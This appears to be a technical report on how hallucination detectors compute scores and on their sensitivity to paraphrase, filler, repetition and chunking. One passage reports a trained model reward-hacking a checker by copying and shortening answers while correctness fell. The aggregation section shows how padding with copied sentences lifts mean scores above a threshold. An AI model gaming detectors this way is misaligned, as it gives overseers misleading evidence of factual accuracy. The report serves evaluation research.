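# Robustness of NLI-based and specialised hallucination detectors to surface changes in text

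## What hallucination detectors measure and what a surface change is

A hallucination detector is a program that scores how well a source document supports a text written from it. The text usually comes from a language model, and might be a summary of a news article or a search assistant's answer based on web pages it retrieved. Models sometimes add information that their sources do not contain, and checking every output by hand would take too long, so developers use detectors instead. Researchers also call these programs factuality metrics or consistency checkers.

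A detector is useful only if its score depends on the text's meaning. If rewording a sentence lowers the score, or repeating it raises the score, the detector is responding at least partly to form.

### Support by a source is not truth

Hallucination detectors measure factual consistency, which means that the source supports everything the text says, whether or not it is true of the world. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, a set of summaries with expert labels, imagine a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of it that calls water odourless would be true but still a hallucination. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, defend this strict definition on practical grounds, because judgments about real-world truth depend on the judge's knowledge and beliefs, while anyone can check a text against its source. They exclude opinions and small talk from the definition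 because these convey no factual information.

True but unsupported additions were once rare enough to ignore. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) note in *SUMMAC* that the summarisers of the time were mostly wrong when they went beyond the source. Newer models have learned more facts. For 21% of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet summaries that Bao and colleagues labelled, the worst fault was an addition that a reader with ordinary background knowledge would accept. They had picked hard cases, so the share in everyday use may differ. A strict detector should still penalise such additions.

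Papers on hallucination use their terms inconsistently. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge and "faithfulness" for agreement with the source. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopts the same usage. Meanwhile, many writers began to call any fluent falsehood a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes this shift, and *HalluLens* (2025) argues against it. Papers on detectors also use "factuality metric" for programs that check text only against the source.

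### Natural language inference and the families of detector

Much of the technology behind hallucination detectors comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, conflicts with it, or does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes a set of 570,000 such pairs, collected by showing people photo captions and asking them to write new ones. The instructions used the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

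- "There are animals outdoors" is **entailed**: if the premise is true, so is this.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is **neutral**. It may be true, but the premise mentions neither puppies nor a stick.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" is **contradicted**, since the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

An NLI model can serve as a detector if the source is used as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Only entailment counts as support. A neutral claim fails, just as a contradicted one does, because the source gives no evidence for it. One mismatch is length, since the premises in that corpus average 14 words and a news article has hundreds.

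NLI-based detectors such as SummaC apply an existing NLI model to pieces of the source and the text, then combine the results. Specialised checkers, of which AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval are the best known, are trained to score source-claim pairs directly. QA-based metrics such as QuestEval generate questions and compare the answers found in the source with those found in the text. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to assess whether the source supports the claim.

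LLM judges need no special training, but they cost more to run than specialised checkers. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on twelve tasks using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 86.1, MiniCheck 80.7 and AlignScore 75.6. The paper's own checker, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 86.4. Checking 1,200 examples cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and $0.10 with the paper's checker. This difference is a strong reason to use a small detector for millions of checks, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

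### How researchers grade a detector

Researchers grade hallucination detectors against human labels. Annotators compare each text with its source, and researchers reduce the annotators' verdicts to two classes, supported and unsupported. The cutoff can be strict. For one news dataset, Honovich and colleagues count a summary as consistent only if every expert rater gave it five out of five.

Most detectors return a number between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose a threshold above which a claim passes. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, use 0.5 for their main comparisons and then test other thresholds. Laban and colleagues tune a separate threshold for each dataset on labelled examples, which many users don't have.

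Suppose a source supports 90 of 100 claims. A detector passes 81 of those 90 and rejects 6 of the 10 unsupported claims. Its true positive rate is 81/90, or 90%, and its true negative rate is 6/10, or 60%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 75%. Plain accuracy is 87%. A program that passes every claim would have a higher plain accuracy, 90%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing. Real collections are often this lopsided. In the six that Laban and colleagues combined, the share of consistent summaries ranges from under 7% to over 90%.

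Detectors with similar balanced accuracy can make different kinds of errors. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, Godbole and Jia found that two detectors both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck had nearly the reverse figures. Of the two, MiniCheck would better suit a hospital that wants to catch errors, and GPT-4 Turbo a newsroom that wants few false alarms.

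The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no fixed threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly drawn supported claim scores higher than a randomly drawn unsupported one. If two supported claims score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unsupported claims score 0.7 and 0.2, the supported claim scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four scores leaves AUROC at 0.75, but every claim now falls below a threshold of 0.5, and balanced accuracy drops from 75% to 50%. An edit that lowers every score by the same proportion can therefore sharply reduce balanced accuracy without changing AUROC.

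Both measures test each claim once, in its original wording, so a detector can score well by relying on surface form when form correlates with support in the data. For example, Honovich and colleagues found that on BEGIN, a dialogue dataset, a simple count of shared words reached an AUROC of 86.4 (out of 100), ahead of a large NLI model at 82.6. In BEGIN, supported replies share far more words with their source than unsupported ones do. On PAWS, where sentences with different meanings use nearly the same words, the same count scored 51.1.

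### LLM-AggreFact and GenAudit

Two collections supply much of the material for studying surface changes. LLM-AggreFact, which Liyan Tang and colleagues assembled in 2024 to test MiniCheck, combines eleven datasets of claims with human labels. As Godbole and Jia set out, it covers news and meeting summaries, answers to long-form questions, fact-checks of chatbot replies, and claims from Wikipedia. The claims are mostly single sentences, and detectors are ranked by their average balanced accuracy. <br>

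The labels contain errors. Si and colleagues cite an audit of LLM-AggreFact and a companion set, HoVer, that classified 9.1% of the examples as ambiguous and 6.6% as mislabelled. The mistakes probably cluster in the difficult cases. When Honovich and colleagues reread examples from their own collection, they found wrong labels in 10 of 100 random examples, but in 35 of 80 that their three best detectors had all missed. A lead of a point or two on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

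For *GenAudit*, which Kundan Krishna and colleagues published in 2024, human annotators made small edits to repair unsupported statements in machine-written summaries, so a researcher can score the same summary before and after the repair. *BUMP* (2022) also consists of near-identical pairs, one faithful and one not. It grades detectors both on whether they rank the two members of a pair correctly and on AUROC. A detector can rank pairs well but have a poor AUROC if its scores for faithful and unfaithful texts overlap across articles.

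### What should move the score

A surface feature is any property of a text that a program can compute without understanding it, such as length, the number of names, or word overlap (the share of the text's words that also occur in the source). A meaning-preserving edit can change surface features but does not change factual consistency. A factual correction turns an unsupported claim into a supported one with as small an edit as possible. A good detector's score should stay the same under meaning-preserving edits and rise under factual corrections.

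Both are necessary. A program that returned 0.5 for every input would have the first property perfectly.

An example in *TRUE* shows the difference. The source, slightly shortened, reads: "Phyllis Schlafly, a leading conservative, has died at her home in Missouri, aged 92." The machine-written summary gave her age as 87, and changing 87 to 92 would be a factual correction. The four edits below start from a claim that is already correct.

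| Edit | Resulting text | Words also in the source | Should the score change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Phyllis Schlafly has died in Missouri, aged 92. | 8 of 8 | – |
| Paraphrase | Phyllis Schlafly was 92 when she passed away in Missouri. | 5 of 10 | No |
| Added filler | It is worth noting that Phyllis Schlafly has died in Missouri, aged 92. | 8 of 13 | No |
| Repetition | Phyllis Schlafly has died in Missouri, aged 92. | 16 of 16 | No |
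| Swapped name | Phyllis Schlafly has died in Minnesota, aged 92. | 7 of 8 | Yes, it should fall |

The one edit that introduces an error replaces a single word. The paraphrase, which is harmless, costs far more word overlap.

The filler row is the most debatable, because the source never says that the death is worth noting. Under the definition in *TRUE*, the phrase is an opinion and does not need to be checked against the source. Detectors do not reliably exclude such phrases. Honovich and colleagues analysed 62 dialogue replies by hand, and ten involved personal remarks of the kind that detectors wrongly treat as unsupported claims.

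Earlier work paid more attention to whether a metric detects factual errors than to whether its score stays stable when only the wording changes. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) lists five conditions for a factuality metric, including sensitivity to errors and agreement with human judgement. It also lists "robustness", but uses the term to mean that the metric should catch every type of error. None of the five conditions requires a score to stay the same when the wording changes and the facts do not.

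To test how sensitive metrics are to errors, researchers planted one, two or three errors in reference summaries. On one-sentence BBC summaries, ROUGE-1, an old measure of shared words, rose when it should have fallen, from 10.61 for the clean text to 10.92 with three errors that did not involve names. ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, did not change when "decreased" replaced "increased" in a sentence about Scotland's energy output. Few people would now choose ROUGE to detect hallucinations, but newer detectors could have a milder form of the same weakness.

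### What people do with the scores

Hallucination detectors can be used to rank language models. The software company Vectara runs a public leaderboard that orders models by how often a detector flags their summaries. Bao and colleagues, most of them at Vectara, tested a dozen detectors on summaries over which popular detectors disagreed, and the best reached a balanced accuracy of 58%. We can infer little from this result about accuracy on easy cases, where detectors mostly agree.

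Detector-based estimates of a system's error rate can also be very inaccurate on ordinary data. For one interview summariser, human labels showed that 49% of summaries contained an unsupported sentence. Godbole and Jia got estimates of 19% from GPT-4 Turbo and 79% from a small MiniCheck model, although the two detectors have nearly equal balanced accuracy on that dataset. If detectors also respond to style, a model that paraphrases freely may rank below one that copies, even if both produce unsupported claims equally often.

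Developers also use detectors as filters, to hold back doubtful outputs or clean training data. A detector that favours certain wordings will keep more sentences with those wordings, and a model trained on the filtered data may pick up the same style.

The pressure on a detector's score is greatest when a model is trained to raise it. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions from retrieved passages, rewarding it for the share of sentences that a checker judged supported. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, but exact match, a measure of whether the answers were correct, fell from 45.5 to 27.6. The answers also shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of words copied verbatim from the passages rose from 39% to 73%.

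Copied sentences are in fact better supported, so the checker was not simply mistaken. In human labels on another dataset, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves. Copying was therefore an easy way for the trained model to be right. If a detector also gave higher scores for filler or repetition, a model could raise its score even more easily, even if its text were wrong.

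## How entailment-based and specialised checkers compute a score

NLI-based detectors and specialised checkers share a basic design. Ordinary code splits the source and the text being checked into pieces, a model scores how well a piece of the source supports a piece of the text, and code combines these scores into a final one. A surface change can affect the final score through the model or the code. Only experiments can show whether the model responds to wording, but the effects of the number and length of the pieces on the code's output can be calculated.

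Researchers still use these designs, though most are old by the field's standards. SummaC dates from 2021, UniEval from 2022, AlignScore and SelfCheckGPT from 2023, and MiniCheck from 2024. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026), a method for writing abstracts of biomedical articles, uses SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck to score its output. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, includes the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (November 2025) tested UniEval alongside MiniCheck.

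### SummaC: every sentence against every sentence

The obvious way to use an NLI model, giving it both texts whole, can miss unsupported claims. In an example from Laban and colleagues, nothing in a four-sentence document supports the last sentence of its three-sentence summary, yet the model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. In pilot experiments, such models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more because real documents differ in length from NLI training pairs.

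SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair. In the example this gives twelve entailment probabilities.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
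| **Highest** | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

SummaC comes in two versions. SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot", because it needs no training beyond that of the NLI model) keeps the highest value in each column and averages the results. If e(i, j) is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, then

score = (1/N) · Σⱼ maxᵢ e(i, j)

Here the score is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3 = 0.67. Without the bad sentence it would be 0.985.

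Keeping only the highest value makes the result depend on a single output of an imperfect model. SummaC-Conv instead uses the whole column. It sorts the values into 50 equal bins between 0 and 1 and counts how many fall into each. With five bins, the first column above would become 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. A small learned layer (a convolution, hence the name) scores the sentence as a weighted sum of these counts. The program then averages the sentence scores as before. Because the layer has only 50 weights, 10,000 training examples were enough to fit it. They came from FactCC, a synthetic dataset made by altering correct summaries by rule, for instance by negating a sentence. On the six datasets that Laban and colleagues combined, SummaC-Conv reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% and SummaC-ZS 72.1%.

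The histogram holds counts rather than proportions, with one entry for each source sentence, so a 40-sentence source produces ten times as many entries as a four-sentence one. Most of the extra entries fall in the lowest bin. Unless training gives that bin a weight near zero, the score of a summary sentence depends partly on a surface feature, the length of the source.

Splitting the texts into sentences helps more with some NLI models than with others. With a model trained only on MNLI, a large general NLI corpus, SummaC-ZS scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs. With the default model, which was also trained on VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset, it scored 72.1% in both settings. Pairing single source sentences with the whole summary did worse, at 68.4%, because one source sentence can rarely support several summary sentences at once.

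SummaC-Conv's scores also tend to be higher on some kinds of text than on others. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) reports that SummaC-Conv's balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact averaged 71.3% with a threshold tuned for each dataset, but 62.1% with a fixed threshold of 0.5. In the same comparison, SummaC-ZS lost 2.5 points, AlignScore 1.8, and the best MiniCheck model 0.4. Without labelled examples for tuning the threshold, SummaC-Conv's accuracy on a new kind of document will probably be closer to the lower figure.

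### AlignScore: the same arithmetic with a broader model

AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) uses the same formula as SummaC-ZS, but each premise is a chunk of about 350 words, ending at a sentence boundary, instead of a single sentence. It also replaces the off-the-shelf NLI model with one trained for the purpose.

Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) examined AlignScore's training set in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*. The set draws on more than 30 datasets from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, fact verification and paraphrase detection. Zha and colleagues took up to 500,000 examples from each dataset, 4.7 million in all, and converted each example to a context, a claim and a label. Depending on the dataset, the label is a yes or no, one of three classes as in NLI, or a number between 0 and 1. They used these examples to train RoBERTa, a language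 model from 2019. At test time, the model scores a pair of context and claim by the probability it assigns to the "aligned" class. AlignScore splits the context into chunks and the claim into sentences, takes each sentence's highest score across the chunks, and averages those scores.

Some of the labels in AlignScore's training data are wrong because of how its unsupported examples were made. Question-answering datasets mostly supply correct answers, but a detector also needs unsupported examples. AlignScore masked the correct answer in the passage, had another model fill the gap, and treated the result as false. Wang and colleagues found that many of these generated answers were similar or identical to the correct one. The training set therefore contains supported claims labelled "unsupported", and some of them may differ from the correct answer only in form.

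In two of their test cases, small edits had very different effects on the trained model's score. The source puts the height of the Blue Ridge Mountains at about 2,000 ft, and a claim with that figure scored 0.98. Changing it to "2000 ft" lowered the score to 0.02. In the other case, changing the name Marie Louise to "Mari Louze" lowered the score only from 0.99 to 0.97. They picked these examples to make a point, so they are weak evidence of how often such things happen. But the swing of 0.96 from one comma must come from the model and not the aggregation rule, since the claim is a single sentence before and after the change.

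### MiniCheck: training on facts that need two sentences

In most of LLM-AggreFact's datasets, a claim breaks down into two to four facts, and the evidence for a single fact may be spread across several sentences of the source. Tang and colleagues argued that earlier checkers handled both situations badly because their training data rarely included them. They generated training examples with GPT-4 because real errors of this kind are expensive to collect and label.

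Their first method starts from a human-written claim and builds documents around it. One such claim says that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, a structure with a capacity of 3,000. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 breaks the claim into separate facts, such as the number of people and the capacity of the stadium.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the capacity, one gives the old figure of 1,500 and the other reports a renovation that doubled it.
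3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all these sentences in its own words, with instructions not to state the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence left out, for example the one about the renovation. If a check confirms that the remaining material no longer supports the fact, the document goes into the training set as one that does not support the claim. In 53% of cases the support survived the omission, and the researchers discarded the document.
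5. They pair both documents with shorter claims made from subsets of the facts. The claim about the 5,000 people has support in both documents, and the claim about capacity in only one.

The same claim appears with both labels, so a model cannot get these examples right from the claim alone. The claim's length, vocabulary and number of names are the same under both labels. Few of the other training sets in this section are designed this way.

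The second method produces more realistic documents. It splits each news article into three parts and has GPT-4 summarise each part in one sentence. The researchers then delete sentences from a part one at a time and ask GPT-4 which facts in the part's summary the remaining text still supports. They also test each summary sentence against the other two parts of the article, which may repeat some of the information.

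Together the two methods produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, an NLI dataset that people wrote to fool existing models, keeping only the examples that had done so. The total of 35,000 is less than a hundredth of AlignScore's training set. Three of the researchers labelled 80 of the synthetic examples, and their agreed verdicts matched the automatic labels in about four cases out of five. Even so, removing the synthetic examples lowered the best model's average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact from 74.7% to 59.9%.

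MiniCheck's model is a fine-tuned version of Flan-T5, a language model, with 770 million parameters. It takes a claim and a chunk of the source, up to 500 words long, and outputs the probability of the answer "1", which means the chunk supports the claim. MiniCheck takes the highest probability across all chunks of all documents and counts the claim as supported if that probability exceeds 0.5.

MiniCheck scores one sentence at a time and does not specify how to score a longer text. *Divide-Prompt-Refine*, for example, treats each sentence of a generated abstract as a separate claim. A user who then reports the share of sentences that passed is still taking a mean, but of zeros and ones instead of probabilities.

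Tang and colleagues also tried splitting each claim into its facts, checking every fact separately and passing the claim only if all of them passed. This raised balanced accuracy by 0.3 points for GPT-4 and 1.1 for AlignScore, but lowered it by 1.4 for the Flan-T5 model. It also multiplied the cost by two to four. They thought nobody should use the method until it clearly improves accuracy.

Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, the model Godbole and Jia studied, is a larger successor. The company fine-tuned InternLM 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on the same mix of 21,000 ANLI examples and 14,000 synthetic ones. It generated the synthetic examples with Llama 3.1 405B, hence the name, and selected them with methods it has not published. The input is still a document and a single sentence, and the output is a label with a probability. For a source about students who meet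 in the library to study for their finals, the claim that they are preparing for an examination gets 0.98, and the claim that they are on vacation gets 0.01. The main practical difference is that the model can take sources under 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) without chunking, which covers nearly everything in LLM-AggreFact.

### UniEval: the probability of "Yes"

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, wanted one model that could rate a summary for coherence, fluency, consistency and relevance. UniEval turns each of these into a yes-or-no question. For consistency it combines the source and a sentence of the summary with the question "Is this claim consistent with the document?" and computes

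score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

from the probabilities that the model gives to the two words. For consistency and fluency it does this sentence by sentence and averages.

The underlying model is T5, an earlier relative of Flan-T5. It was first trained on about 186,000 general yes-or-no examples, including NLI pairs, and then on 30,000 examples for each quality. Half of the consistency examples are human-written reference summaries of news articles, and half are summaries damaged by a program that swaps words for their antonyms, edits numbers, replaces names or prunes the syntax. One damaged sentence begins "The request wasn't rejected by Mr Justice Tugendhat last year" and ends by saying that the Court of Appeal upheld this decision.

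That sentence is inconsistent with its source, but it is also slightly odd English. A model could separate some damaged summaries from human ones by their awkwardness, without consulting the source. UniEval's final version might also confuse consistency with fluency because it uses one set of weights for all four questions and was trained on fluency just before consistency. The fluency examples were made by repeating, deleting or shuffling stretches of text, so the model had already learned to score repetition lower, though for fluency rather than consistency.

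There is some evidence that UniEval's measures of consistency and fluency overlap. Zhong and colleagues trained separate versions of UniEval, each for a single quality, and compared them with human ratings of news summaries. The version trained for consistency had a rank correlation of 0.47 with human ratings of consistency, and the version trained for fluency had a correlation of 0.28 with the same ratings. Part of the fluency version's correlation may be legitimate, because clumsy summaries may contain more errors and the general training stage included NLI data. Still, readers cannot assume that a UniEval score reflects only how well the source supports the summary.

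### SelfCheckGPT-NLI: samples in place of a source

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks a text without using a source. It relies on the idea that a model will be consistent about facts it has learned, while invented details will vary between answers. It generates a main answer, then randomly samples 20 more answers to the same prompt. In the NLI version, each sample serves as the premise for every sentence of the main answer. A sentence's score is its average probability of contradicting the samples, so a higher score suggests that the sentence is invented.

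Unlike the other tests here, this one measures agreement among samples rather than support by a document. A mistake that the model repeats in every sample therefore scores as well as a fact. The same calculation can be used with a document, though. Manakul and colleagues also ran the method with the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article in place of the samples, which makes it an ordinary NLI-based detector. On 238 biographies written by GPT-3, its scores for whole passages had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, compared with 0.74 when it used the samples.

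The original formula leaves out the neutral class:

P(contradict) = c / (e + c)

where e and c are the NLI model's probabilities for entailment and contradiction. Suppose a sentence has little to do with a sample and the NLI model gives 0.02 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.08 for contradiction. The formula returns 0.08/0.10 = 0.80, a strong alarm based on the small remainder that the neutral class left over. The implementation in *OpenHalDet* uses the contradiction probability as it stands, 0.08, and raises no alarm. For remarks that state no facts about the subject, such as courtesies, this difference could decide the verdict.

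The two versions also combine sentence scores differently. Manakul and colleagues average them to score a passage, while *OpenHalDet* uses the highest contradiction score among the sentences.

### What each aggregation rule does when text is added

Take a text of m sentences with an average score of s, and add k sentences that each score t. Under a mean, the new score is

(m·s + k·t) / (m + k)

Adding k sentences with average score t to a text of m sentences with average score s changes the overall score by k·(t − s)/(m + k). The score therefore rises whenever the added sentences score above the current average, even if the original sentences stay the same. It approaches t as k grows.

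Suppose a text consists of one false sentence that scores 0.10, and a writer adds sentences copied from the source, each scoring 0.95.

| Copied sentences added | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.865 | 0.10 |

One copied sentence is enough to lift the text over a threshold of 0.5. In general, passing a threshold θ between s and t takes more than m·(θ − s)/(t − θ) added sentences. For θ = 0.8, this is 0.70/0.15, or about 4.7, so five sentences are enough. A stricter threshold requires more copied sentences, but it prevents the trick only if it is at least as high as the copied sentences' score.

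The mean is appropriate for a user who wants to know what share of a text is false. A text with one false sentence in ten has a smaller share of falsehood than a text consisting of one false sentence, so its score should be higher. The mean is a problem when the score is used to judge whether the text is factually consistent. Under the definition used here, every statement needs support, so a text with one false sentence is inconsistent even if all the others are supported.

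SummaC-ZS, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore and UniEval average over sentences, so the formula applies to each. It also applies to the original SelfCheckGPT, but lower scores are better there, so adding sentences with low contradiction scores lowers the average and makes the text look safer.

The same formula also lowers the score when a harmless sentence is added. If three correct sentences average 0.95 and a closing courtesy scores 0.05, the result is (2.85 + 0.05)/4 = 0.725. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) reports a real case from its entry in a competition for systems that write fact-checking articles. One of the competition's measures splits the generated article into chunks, finds the best entailment score for each against a reference article, and averages the scores (it also does the same in the other direction). When the team added one templated sentence that matched nothing in the reference,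 the entailment score fell by 0.032. They concluded that it was safest to keep the number of chunks fixed and put new material into the existing ones. This is sensible advice for winning the competition, but where the sentence breaks fall has no bearing on whether an article is accurate.

The formula covers only text added as separate sentences. A phrase inserted into an existing sentence does not change m, and its effect depends on how the model scores the longer sentence.

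Under a minimum, a text's score is that of its worst sentence. Adding a sentence with score t changes the text's score to min(old score, t), so supported additions cannot hide an unsupported sentence. The rule that every fact must pass, which Tang and colleagues tried on single claims, works the same way with yes-or-no verdicts. *OpenHalDet* takes the maximum of the sentences' contradiction scores, r. This picks the same sentence as the minimum of 1 − r, and adding sentences with lower r does not change the result.

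Taking the minimum sentence score tends to rate long, accurate answers below short, accurate ones, because a longer text gives the detector more chances to be wrong and one mistake is enough to fail the whole text. Suppose the source supports every sentence of a text, and the detector wrongly fails 5% of supported sentences, independently. Then a three-sentence text passes with probability 0.95³, or 86%, a ten-sentence text with probability 60%, and a 20-sentence text with probability 36%. Real errors are probably not independent, which would make the decline less steep.

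Laban and colleagues tried all three rules in SummaC-ZS. Balanced accuracy was 72.1% with the mean over summary sentences, 68.8% with the minimum and 69.1% with the maximum. The maximum did no worse than the minimum on this benchmark, even though it would let one copied sentence give a high score to a summary that is otherwise invented. The summaries in these datasets usually have three sentences or fewer, and nobody had padded them to raise a score. Accuracy on such data is therefore a poor guide to how well a rule will work once a model or a person has a reason to pad.

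### What happens when the source is cut into chunks

SummaC-ZS, AlignScore and MiniCheck all take the maximum score across pieces of the source, so a sentence counts as supported if any one piece supports it. This works when the evidence is in one place, but the detectors have no step that combines evidence from different pieces, so they can miss support for a claim that joins two facts. In the Tijuana example, a piece that mentions the old capacity of 1,500 and a piece that mentions the doubling would both score low on the claim that the stadium holds 3,000, even though the document as a whole supports it.

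Chunk boundaries fall largely by accident of layout. Suppose a source is cut into chunks of L words, with the boundaries at random positions. Two supporting sentences that start d words apart then have a roughly d/L chance of being separated if d is smaller than L, and are always separated if d is larger. Sentences 100 words apart end up in different chunks about 29% of the time with AlignScore's 350-word chunks, and 20% of the time with MiniCheck's 500-word chunks. Adding a paragraph at the top of the source can move every boundary below it, and so change the score of a claim unrelated to that paragraph.

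Sources are often long enough for this to matter. In ClaimVerify, the part of LLM-AggreFact made up of search engines' answers, sources average 1,841 words. AlignScore splits a source of that length into six chunks, and MiniCheck splits it into four. SummaC treats every source sentence as a separate premise, so it splits any evidence that spans two sentences. For this reason Tang and colleagues ran SummaC on paragraphs instead of sentences, and found it more accurate and faster on their collection. On the older news summaries, Laban and colleagues had found paragraphs no better than sentences, and blocks of two sentences slightly better than either. The best size seems to depend on how widely the evidence for each claim is spread through its source.

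Godbole and Jia isolated the effect of chunking by running Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which can take a long document whole, on the same claims with and without chunking. On documents of more than 500 words, the model with chunking labelled claims "attributable", their term for supported, 6% less often on average. It passed fewer of the supported claims and rejected more of the unsupported ones. Changes from a rejection on the full document to a pass with chunks stayed below 5% throughout. A summariser that combines distant parts of a document will therefore lose more points than one that rephrases a single passage, even if both are accurate.

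Chunking also pushes scores up, because taking the maximum over more pieces gives the model more chances to wrongly accept an unsupported claim. If, for illustration, the chance of a wrong acceptance is 2% per piece and the pieces are independent, the overall chance is 11% for six chunks and nearly 50% for the 33 sentences of an average FactCC document. SummaC-Conv tries to repair this weakness by using the whole column. In Godbole and Jia's experiment, the drop in scores from splitting evidence evidently outweighed this increase.

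Using the whole source does not always give better results than splitting it into chunks. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) tested a GPT-4-based metric with several chunk sizes, taking each summary sentence's maximum score across chunks and then averaging over sentences. Chunks of 1,024 tokens gave better results than the full input, but chunks of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 gave worse ones. The proposed explanation is that language models still handle short inputs better. That would explain the result for 1,024 tokens but hardly the others, since 2,048 tokens is also much shorter than a full document. The pattern may be partly due to chance. Still, it suggests that a model's difficulty with long inputs can harm results as much as splitting the evidence does, though this may differ for newer models.

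### Where surface form can enter

The table lists where a change of form could affect each detector's score. The columns on cutting and combining follow from how each detector works. The middle column names features of the model or its training that make sensitivity to wording plausible, but for most of them only measurement can show whether the detector is actually sensitive.

| Detector | Cutting the source | Scoring a pair | Combining sentences |
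|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | Single sentences, so evidence spread over two is lost; a longer source offers more chances of a false match | NLI model trained mostly on short pairs | Mean: padding raises a low score, neutral remarks lower a high one |
| SummaC-Conv | Single sentences; the length of the source changes the histogram | The same NLI model, plus 50 weights learned from summaries altered by rule | Mean |
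| AlignScore | Chunks of about 350 words | Some supported claims carry the wrong label in training; one comma in a number moved a score by 0.96 | Mean |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | Chunks of 500 words | Synthetic training claims are short, with averages of 12 and 19 words for the two methods | Left to the user; a share of passed sentences is a mean |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | None below 32,000 tokens | Synthetic examples of the same kind, written by a different model | Left to the user |
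| UniEval | None described; the source goes in as context | Rule-damaged examples may sound odd; the same weights also judge fluency | Mean |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | No source; each sample is one premise, which *OpenHalDet* truncates at 512 tokens | The original formula drops the neutral class, so irrelevant remarks can raise an alarm | Mean in the original; highest contradiction in *OpenHalDet*, which penalises length |

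## Word overlap and other shortcuts

Researchers were testing how NLI models respond to wording before SummaC and the specialised checkers existed. They found that a model can do well on an NLI test by using shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the right label but don't determine it. For detectors, the most important shortcut is word overlap, since a source usually supports text copied from it.

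### Guessing the label without the premise

An NLI label describes the relation between two texts, so it should not be predictable from only one of them. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) by training fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a text, on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, the photo-caption corpus of Bowman and colleagues, it got 67.0% of the labels right, while always choosing the most common label would get 34.3%. On MNLI the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%.

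The clues came from the people who wrote the hypotheses. They had to write one sentence of each kind for every premise, and many relied on habits. For an entailed sentence, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral one, they added a purpose or a cause. For a contradiction, they used a negation or said that everyone in the photo was asleep. Some of these habits may have come from the official instructions, whose example changed two dogs to "animals outdoors" and added "to catch a stick" to make a neutral sentence. Length was also a clue, since half of the neutral hypotheses in SNLI had nine or more words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

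Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into easy examples, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. Some of the hard examples probably also require harder inference, so the gap does not show exactly how much the models relied on the clues. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) shows that the problem was common. On six of the ten NLI datasets it covers, a model given only the hypothesis clearly beat always guessing the most common label.

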